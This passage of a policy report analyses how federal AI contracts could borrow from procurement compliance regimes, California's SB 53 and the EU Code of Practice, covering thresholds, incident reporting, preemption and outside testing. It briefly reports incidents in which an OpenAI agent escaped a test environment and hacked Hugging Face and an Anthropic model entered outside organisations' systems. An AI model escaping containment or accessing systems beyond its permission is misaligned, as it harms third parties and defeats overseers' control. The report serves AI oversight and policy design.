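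One NASA contractor filed only one report, at the end of the contract. In four other cases, contractors started filing certain required reports only after GAO asked about them. Agency officials blamed heavy workloads, a habit of paying more attention to awarding contracts than to managing them, and a reporting system that did not alert anyone when a report was missing. The sample is too small to rank agencies, but GSA had every required report for its six contracts, which shows that full reporting is possible.

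The Defense Department's inspector general examined 50 Army contracts in 2018 and found that six, worth $330.7 million, had neither a subcontracting plan nor a determination that there was no work to subcontract.

Three years later, GAO's *Small Business Subcontracting* (2023) reported on group interviews with 46 contracting officers at six agencies. The officers said contractors almost always met their goals, but in government-wide data for 2022, only 63% of contractors filing final reports said they had met their overall small-business goal. Only one officer recalled giving a contractor a poor rating for subcontracting, and none recalled their office ever charging damages. A 1988 GAO review had also found that agencies took no remedial action when contractors missed their subcontracting goals.

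The legal standard is a large part of the problem, because missing a goal is not in itself a breach. The contractor must have failed to make a good-faith effort, and the FAR defines that failure as a "willful or intentional" failure to follow the plan. In one case officers described to GAO, a construction contractor neither met its goals nor showed that it had tried. The agency's lawyers still concluded that they could not prove a lack of good faith, partly because they would have had to show suitable subcontractors were available. A framework clause that excuses any departure made in good faith would probably be just as hard to enforce.

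The Small Business Administration (SBA) also carries out in-depth compliance reviews, but it did only six a year in 2021 and 2022. The contractors it reviewed generally failed to meet all the requirements, and most of those reviewed in 2021 were still out of compliance at the follow-up. SBA officials said these companies were atypical because they tended to do most of their business with private customers and so paid less attention to federal rules. The leading AI developers fit that description fairly well, though contractors in general may not.

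None of this shows whether the plans led to more work for small businesses. The agency and the contractor negotiate the goals, and one officer told GAO that they choose achievable ones. A contractor that met its goal might have given small businesses as much work anyway, and GAO had no comparison group of similar contracts without plans.

### Anti-trafficking plans and ethics codes

The government doesn't even have to ask contractors for their anti-trafficking plans, and GAO found gaps in both oversight and the plans themselves. In GAO's *Human Trafficking* (2021), 12 of 14 Army and Navy contracting staff said they didn't know about their oversight duties on trafficking. A later GAO review covered 12 contracts at four agencies, and nine of them missed at least one anti-trafficking requirement. GAO obtained six plans from contractors, and four lacked something the rules required. These are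 small samples, but the faults were basic enough for a reader with a checklist to catch.

The ethics clause relies less on the government reviewing contractors' documents. A contractor must have a written code within 30 days of award but doesn't have to file it with the agency. Many contractors must also set up training and internal controls. A contractor must tell the agency's inspector general in writing when it has credible evidence of fraud, bribery or certain other offences connected with the contract. If a senior manager knowingly fails to make that disclosure in time, the government can debar the company.

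The duty to disclose is the useful part for AI, because it gives the government information when something has gone wrong. No one appears to have studied whether the codes changed anyone's conduct, as researchers have done for affirmative action. The clause also exempts sellers of commercial products and services from setting up the training and internal controls. A drafter should not copy this exemption, because the government usually buys frontier AI as a commercial service.

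### What carries over to AI

Compliance is much easier to review when there are few suppliers. OFCCP evaluated only about 2% of its sites each year, mostly without visiting them, because it had far too many to cover. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most of them publish their frameworks, so the government could easily get every framework and read it before award and again after each revision. It would still need someone with the time and knowledge to do the reading, and the subcontracting record suggests that busy contracting officers will neglect this once a contract is signed.

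But having few suppliers also makes debarment, the heaviest penalty, a less credible threat. OFCCP rarely debarred contractors even when it had thousands of others available. An agency that depends on one of three or four leading models would be even more reluctant. Smaller penalties are more realistic, such as withholding payment for affected deliverables, which the Energy Department's AI clause allows. But agencies must be willing to impose them, and they left the damages for subcontracting unused.

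A bigger difference is that catastrophic AI risk has no agreed outcome measure. Researchers could discover that affirmative action plans had stopped working because they could count who worked where. Ten years without an AI disaster might mean that frameworks work, that the danger was smaller than feared, or that everyone was lucky. An agency would therefore have to check actions it can observe, such as whether the company ran a promised test before release or had the promised security in place. Being able to measure something is not enough, though, since officers missed shortfalls in the subcontracting plans even when those plans had clear numbers.

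The old regimes also relied on the government being able to repair harm afterwards. OFCCP could obtain back pay and job offers for people who had faced discrimination, so checking a small sample after the fact made some sense. No payment would make up for an attack that killed thousands of people, so the most important checks on AI have to happen before a model is released, and they have to be quick. In 2015, OFCCP evaluations took an average of 247 days when they found nothing wrong and 1,487 days when they found discrimination. At that pace, a company would often have replaced both its framework and its model before a reviewer finished.

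A president can also end a plan duty that rests only on an executive order. President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on his second day in office, in January 2025, and the Department of Labor rescinded the regulations effective October 26, 2026. Congress required subcontracting plans in the Small Business Act, so a president cannot end them by order. An executive order may be the quickest way to get a framework clause into federal contracts, but a later president could remove the clause just as quickly.

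## California's SB 53 as a benchmark

SB 53 is probably the easiest law for a drafter to borrow from. The large American developers already have to follow it, its definitions are ready to use, and the main frontier AI bill in Congress copies much of its wording. Its weakness is that it lists the subjects a framework must address but leaves nearly all of the content to the developer.

### Which companies and risks it covers

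The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers must have a framework. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

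A federal buyer might want wider coverage than SB 53 requires. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue would not need a framework under the law, however capable its model. A large developer's framework needs to cover only its frontier models, so it might not cover a smaller model that an agency buys from the same company.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

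- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyber part of the definition covers only attacks in which a model acts without oversight, so it appears to exclude an attack on a power grid in which human hackers direct the model throughout. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An agency that plans to use a model for its own hazardous work may want to remove that exclusion.

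### The ten subjects

Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, where the framework duty now sits, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" each of these:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into its framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
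3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders;
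8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

This is hard to improve on as a list of topics. The tenth is especially useful because GSA's AI clause concerns the product that government staff use and would not cover a dangerous model that a company runs only for itself. The seventh could be clearer, since "unreleased" might mean weights that the company has not made public or only the weights of models it has not launched. A contract could say "nonpublic" instead.

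### What else the law requires

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, implement it and comply with it. The duty to implement and comply makes a voluntary promise legally binding, and it is the most valuable part of the law for a drafter to copy.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company that expected to miss a commitment could apparently drop it first and explain why up to a month later.

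A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic information such as the release date, intended uses, and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. They can include all of this in their usual model card.

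For risks from internal use, large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law allows the state to pass incident reports and reports from employees to the federal government, but it does not mention passing on these summaries. An agency that wants them should ask for copies in the contract.

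The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making them about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. This ban would work well in a contract because it covers blog posts and sales material as well as official filings.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. They do not routinely have to show that version to anyone.

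SB 53 sets penalties by severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must have a framework. Losing a large federal contract could cost far more.

### How a thin framework could satisfy the law

The second subject, thresholds, shows the limit best. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses them. SB 53 does not say how much help with a weapon is too much, which test result would show it, or what chance of disaster is acceptable. Two imaginary companies could address every subject and still promise very different things:

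| Subject | Thin framework | Strong framework |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "We consider whether a model could significantly assist with a biological weapon." | A model crosses the threshold if novices who use it pass a fixed set of tests twice as often as novices with only the internet. |
| Mitigations | "We apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." | The company will not release a model past the threshold until outside testers have spent 200 hours failing to defeat its filters. |
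| Release decision | "Senior leaders review the results." | A named officer must approve the release in writing, and the board receives any objections. |
| Third parties | "We consult outside experts where useful." | An outside laboratory repeats the weapons tests before every major release. |
| Weight security | "We follow industry practice." | The company reaches a stated level on the RAND scale before any model crosses the threshold. |

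Suppose each company tests a new model and finds that novices who use it pass three times as often. Under the strong framework, the model has crossed the threshold. If the company releases it before the filter tests are finished, the company breaks its own framework and California can seek a penalty. The company with the thin framework can decide that the help is not "significant", release its model immediately and truthfully report that it followed its framework. It would still have to publish a summary of the test and the result, which might embarrass it if the summary were detailed enough to show outsiders what happened.

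SB 53 presumably sets some minimum for what counts as a framework. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that a page of good intentions contains no protocols. But a company with a thin framework could meet that objection by describing its meetings and sign-offs at length without committing itself to any result.

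Real frameworks also vary, though not quite this much. The Future of Life Institute's grades still varied widely five months after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the law has not brought the weaker frameworks up to the level of the stronger ones. A low grade does not suggest a violation, because the graders were not judging legal compliance.

### Compliance since January 2026

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. The framework mainly covers models that outside customers use, so a reviewer should check where Anthropic addresses the tenth subject, internal use.

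Anthropic's voluntary policy remains in place alongside the framework that SB 53 requires. If a contract only required the company to follow "its published safety framework", the parties could disagree about which document that meant, and the company would prefer the one with fewer commitments. The contract should therefore name the document and its version.

Official evidence about compliance is scarce so far. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report is not due until January 1, 2027. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, so it will not show whether companies followed their frameworks.

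The closest thing to enforcement is a case against OpenAI. The state announced a subpoena over an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta then sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta blames the lack of safeguards for a hack of Hugging Face (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

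The state still has to prove these allegations. Public nuisance and deception claims don't depend on SB 53, so the case tests the framework duty only if the complaint also includes a claim under that law.

The incident points to a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, or had caused damage on a catastrophic scale. A federal agency would surely want to know about such a break-in.

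### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are now law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists both as enacted and describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A law's duties can take effect well after it is enacted, so a contract that cites either law should give the date the relevant duty begins. Illinois's audit provisions matter mainly for the choice of reviewer.

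The New York bill originally went further than California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes the version that the legislature passed in 2025 as requiring reasonable safeguards and barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. SB 53 sets no such standard for the content of a company's safety measures. The group's description predates the signing of the New York law, so a drafter should check the enacted text before borrowing the standard.

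The federal version is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it still in committee in early September. Trahan proposed revisions on November 19, so anyone borrowing from the July text should compare it with the latest version. The table uses the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

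| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Required content | Ten subjects | Nine subjects, plus minimum requirements that the Commerce Department must issue within 180 days of enactment |
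| Incident reports | Within 15 days; loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury | Within 72 hours; loss of control counts without any injury |
| Redacted material | The developer keeps the full version | The developer also sends the full version to the Commerce Department |
| False statements | Covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework | Covers only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports |
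| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Who can sue | California's attorney general | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

The spending test would cover the well-funded start-up that SB 53 misses. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with cyber weapons, so it would leave a less obvious gap in covering human hackers.

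The bill's biggest improvement is its minimum requirements, because officials could use them to describe an acceptable threshold. But officials might also just restate the nine subjects that the bill says the requirements must address. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says frameworks would have to conform to these requirements, but the July text does not repeat this in the section that creates the framework duty and its penalties. A company might therefore argue that it could not be fined for falling short of them.

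SB 53 requires a framework to cover applying mitigations, which makes it a better model than the federal bill on this point. The federal bill's nine subjects omit this, although a later item refers to "such mitigation" as if it were included. The omission looks like a drafting error, and a contract that copied the federal list would repeat it.

The July bill differs considerably from the discussion draft its sponsors released in June. Under the draft, the director of CAISI would license the outside organisations that check developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Nat Purser of the policy group AVERI, quoted by Capitol Releases, welcomed the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on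 Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. SB 53 gives them several, including an anonymous one inside large companies.

### The case for SB 53 as a federal floor

Using SB 53 as a minimum would add little work for large developers, since they already write the documents. It would also save them from reconciling another set of definitions. CSIS sees an emerging consensus among states on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's report argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

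According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has gone further and proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop the states from regulating. The proposal is good evidence that OpenAI can accept duties of this kind, but weaker evidence that the duties are strong enough, because a company has an obvious reason to support a modest national rule that blocks stricter state ones.

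Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. The group's main complaint is that nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their commitments. California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so it might enforce the law only in egregious cases. The group also points out that SB 53 sets no standard for the commitments themselves, that Congress would struggle to keep such a law up to date, and that the law gives officials no emergency powers.

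The last two objections matter much less for a contract. An agency can change the terms in its next solicitation without waiting for Congress, and it can reserve the right to stop using a model. It could not order a developer to withdraw the model from everyone else, since ordinary purchase contracts don't give buyers that power.

The complaints about checking and standards apply fully to SB 53. If a contract clause copied the law word for word, the agency would get a document it could already download, and the company would face a second penalty for breaking promises it chose for itself. The law's ten subjects are still a sensible starting list, but the agency would have to add what each answer must contain and how the company will prove it kept its promises.

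### What federal preemption would do to a contract

Congress can override, or preempt, a state law, and SB 53 says that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

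The word "new" leaves some room to argue that SB 53 would survive because it is already in force. But the summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The June draft's preemption would have lasted three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version covers fewer subjects, but its preemption section has no end date.

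Preemption would stop California from enforcing the law. It would not automatically cancel a term in a federal contract, which is not a state law, so the result would depend on how the drafter had used SB 53:

- If the contract says only that the contractor must comply with SB 53, the company could argue that it no longer has anything to comply with.
- If the contract requires a framework that meets section 22757.12 as it stood on a particular date, the duty should survive, because the parties have adopted the text as their own. The fixed date also prevents California from changing a federal contract by amending its law.
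- If the contract sets out the subjects and duties itself and never mentions SB 53, preemption of the state law should make no difference to them.

Spelling out the duties in the contract takes an extra page or so and is the safest choice. The agency would still lose some support from the state, because California could no longer fine a company for breaking its framework. The company might also stop sending the state incident reports and internal-use summaries. If it did, an agency entitled only to copies of those filings would receive nothing, so the contract should require the information directly.

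A federal contract can also weaken SB 53 by accident. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If an agency's confidentiality clause barred a company from publishing test results that SB 53 requires it to disclose, the state requirement would not apply. The agency could avoid this by adding a sentence to the contract that preserves the company's public reporting duties.

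The FRONTIER Act could also limit the agency's own remedies. It would make emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce the only way for any federal agency to restrict a developer's deployment of a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company might argue that this bars an agency from suspending a contract for that reason. The agency could more easily defend a suspension if the contract let it suspend use because the company had missed a specific duty, such as a promised test before release.

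## The EU Code of Practice as a benchmark

The EU's Code of Practice is probably the most demanding set of framework requirements that the large American developers have agreed to follow. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets its thresholds, whereas the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires the thresholds to be measurable. The chapter also requires outside testing of most new frontier models and a long report to the regulator on each release. A federal contract could borrow many of these requirements. However, the fullest documents companies write under the Code go only to the regulator in Brussels, and an American agency has no right to see them.

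### The law and the signatories

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in Europe to assess and reduce that risk. Roughly, these are models about as capable as the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm.

The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. For companies that follow the Code, the Commission concentrates on checking that they keep to it, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and prove compliance another way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, according to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

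In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The safety chapter probably doesn't apply to many of these, because they build nothing powerful enough. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

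Meta is the main company that has refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025 and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

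The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, however, started on time. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

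The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions under Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is now looking into two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal cases could open in December, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the decision may slip into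 January. They would be the first cases under these rules, so nobody knows yet how strictly the AI Office will read the Code.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers these incidents. The models escaped during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, including development before release, so the AI Office might not be able to enforce some of them. A federal contract would avoid this problem because the company would owe the duty under the contract.

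The AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The framework and its yearly assessment

The chapter has ten commitments, and the first is to write, follow and update a framework. The framework must set out the company's thresholds and the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest threshold its models have reached so far. An agency planning purchases several years ahead would find that forecast useful.

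The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. Each update needs a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. This rule would have required xAI and Google DeepMind to explain why they weakened their frameworks in 2025.

At least once a year after release, the company must also assess the framework itself. A serious incident or near miss can bring the assessment forward. It has two parts:

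- **Adequacy.** Are the framework's measures right for the company's current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months?
- **Adherence.** Did the company follow the framework? It must list each departure and the reason for it, and write a plan to fix anything likely to cause another.

This is a good starting text for an adherence report because a company must record its failures as well as its successes. But the company assesses itself, and the chapter doesn't require it to send the result to the AI Office unless the office asks.

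### Risks and thresholds

Under the second commitment, every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The cyber category covers both attacks by human hackers using a model and attacks by models acting alone.

A signatory must also search for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. Most companies in the SaferAI study made no such commitment.

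The third commitment, on analysis, requires the company to test the model, work out how harm could happen, estimate how likely and severe it would be, and keep monitoring after release. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. For example, if criminals could retrain the model to remove its refusals, the testers should try that too. The risk estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", so even the Code doesn't require a numerical risk tolerance.

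The fourth commitment, which does the most to rule out vague frameworks, requires the company to decide what risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, the company must set measurable capability thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers". At least one must be a threshold the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain why its thresholds keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

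A framework whose only threshold is that a model could "significantly assist" with a biological weapon wouldn't pass, because nobody can measure that. Suppose a company instead sets the threshold at novices succeeding twice as often with the model as without it. In its tests, they succeed 1.4 times as often, but the company thinks skilled attackers might get results 50% better than its testers did. The true figure could then be 2.1, so the company should treat the model as past the threshold.

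However, the Code doesn't require the threshold to be set at twice as often. A company could choose ten times as often if it justified the choice. The company must not continue developing, releasing or using a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but it makes that judgement itself. A federal agency that copied this commitment would get thresholds it could check, but would still need someone to judge whether they were too high.

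### Safeguards and security

The fifth commitment is fairly loose about safeguards against misuse. The safeguards must be "appropriate" and hold up against deliberate attempts to defeat them. The Code gives examples, such as filtering what users send and limiting early access to vetted users, but leaves the choice to the company.

The sixth commitment, on security, is much more specific. The company must protect its model against insiders and against an outside team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An appendix lists objectives and a default measure for each. For example, the default measure for tracking every copy of the weights is a secure register of all the devices and places that store them. The company may use a different measure that achieves the same objective.

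This format would suit a contract well because a contracting officer could check whether the company uses the default measures, and would need an expert mainly when it has chosen something else. The main gap is that foreign governments aren't named as attackers and are covered only under "other expected threat actors". An agency worried about state-backed theft should name foreign governments explicitly. The commitment also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, which seems reasonable because thieves would gain little from stealing it.

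### Model reports and outside testing

Under the seventh commitment, the company must send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time it releases it. The report must contain:

- a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would fail;
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
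- the safeguards, their limitations, and how the company meets its security goal;
- available reports from outside evaluators;
- a broad description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

For its most capable models, the company usually has to send an update every six months. The required reporting goes far beyond a typical public model card, and the random samples make it harder to report only flattering examples. But the AI Office doesn't approve the model in advance. It may receive the report on release day, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim version and the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith.

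The Code also requires qualified outsiders to test the model before release. They can't depend on the company financially or take direction from it, and they need enough access, information and time. For most tests, the Code suggests at least 20 business days.

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must expect no materially new way for the model to cause harm, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other known reason to think it is riskier. A new flagship will rarely qualify, but a small, cheap model of the kind an agency might buy in bulk could. The earlier model may have been released before the Code existed, so it might never have gone through the full process.

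The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early and can't appoint any. A public call lasting 20 business days is the Code's example of a sufficient search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model. Because there are few qualified evaluators, a company could use this exception often. A federal contract could narrow it by requiring the company to tell the agency when a search fails, so that the government can provide or suggest an evaluator.

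After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. No company in the SaferAI study had made such a promise, so a drafter could borrow this wording.

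### Responsibility, incidents and records

The eighth commitment divides responsibility for risk into overseeing it, managing it, monitoring it, and checking that the whole system works. A large company can satisfy this by, among other things, giving the monitoring job to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for these roles that a contract reviewer could also use.

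The ninth commitment sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

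A company would have to report a serious breach, such as its model hacking another firm, even if nobody is hurt. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Under the tenth commitment, the company keeps detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. It hands them over only if the AI Office asks.

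### What a US agency could not see

The Code gives the regulator much more than it gives the public.

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of its completion | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Model report | Full text, normally by release | A summary, on the same condition |
| Yearly assessment of the framework | Only on request | Nothing |
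| Incident reports | Everything the Code requires | Nothing |
| Detailed records of design, tests and safeguards | Only on request | Nothing |

Companies can remove commercially sensitive material from the summaries, along with anything that would make their safeguards easier to defeat. If a model is similarly safe or safer, they don't have to publish a summary of its report. Evaluators can publish their own findings but aren't required to.

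A US agency that only required contractors to follow the Code would therefore see roughly what any member of the public sees. It also couldn't count on getting the rest from the EU's AI Office, which must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the Act. The contract would need to give the agency its own right to the full framework, each model report, the yearly assessment and any incident reports. Most of these documents will already exist, so the extra work should be small, though companies will want the contract to protect their trade secrets.

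Even the AI Office's copy of a model report may be incomplete, because the Code lets a company remove material if national security law requires it. For example, an American developer might have to leave out the results of classified weapons tests, even though a US agency with the right clearances could read them. The contract should therefore ask for the fullest version that the agency may lawfully receive.

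### Objections to using it in a US contract

A federal contract tied to a European code would depend on rules that the US government doesn't control, and the Omnibus shows that the EU is willing to change the Act. The chapter also requires readers to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance, so a clause that only cited the Code could let EU officials influence what an American contract means. Copying the useful parts into the contract would avoid this, as it does for SB 53. The Code would need more rewriting than SB 53, though, because it refers to the AI Office throughout and defines systemic risk partly by its effect on the EU market.

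The vague terms "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" appear throughout the Code's chapter, and they would be just as vague if copied into a contract. A regulator with technical staff can give them meaning over time, but a contracting officer would struggle to reject a deliverable for falling short of them. The parts most worth copying are therefore those with a date, a number or a yes-or-no answer.

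Companies that already sell in Europe have a weaker objection to the compliance burden. The Decoder reported that Google signed the Code despite warning that the Act and Code could slow development, delay approvals and expose trade secrets. The burden would be more serious for an American start-up with no European customers, which would have to build the whole process for one buyer. The Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their model reports, and a contract could do the same.

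Uncertain enforcement matters mainly if an agency plans to rely on the AI Office's judgement. No enforcement decision yet shows what a satisfactory framework looks like, so the agency can learn what a company promised from its signature, but very little about whether the company has kept that promise.

Political resistance may be the hardest objection to overcome. When the Commission released the first list of signatories, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). GSA's March 2026 draft clause then asked contractors to disclose whether they had modified or configured an AI system to meet a non-federal regulatory framework, but it did not ban such changes. A company that had trained its model to refuse certain requests because of the Code would probably have had to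 disclose this, while one that had only written a model report probably would not.

Either of GSA's later revisions could have removed this term, so contractors should check the final text. If it is still there, adding a clause that requires compliance with the EU Code would look odd, because the government would be asking companies to adopt foreign rules and also to disclose that they had.

An administration that has ordered agencies not to buy "woke AI" would likely object to the Code listing discrimination and hateful content as examples of risks. The parts on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and theft of model weights are much closer to the government's existing concerns. A drafter could restate those parts in American terms and leave out the rest.

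### How far suppliers already do the work

The best reply to these objections is that most major suppliers have already agreed to do this work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all signed the safety chapter. Much of the chapter grew out of what companies were already doing voluntarily. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft, measure by measure, with leading companies' existing commitments and practices. The final text differs from that draft, so the comparison can't show how much of the current Code companies already followed.

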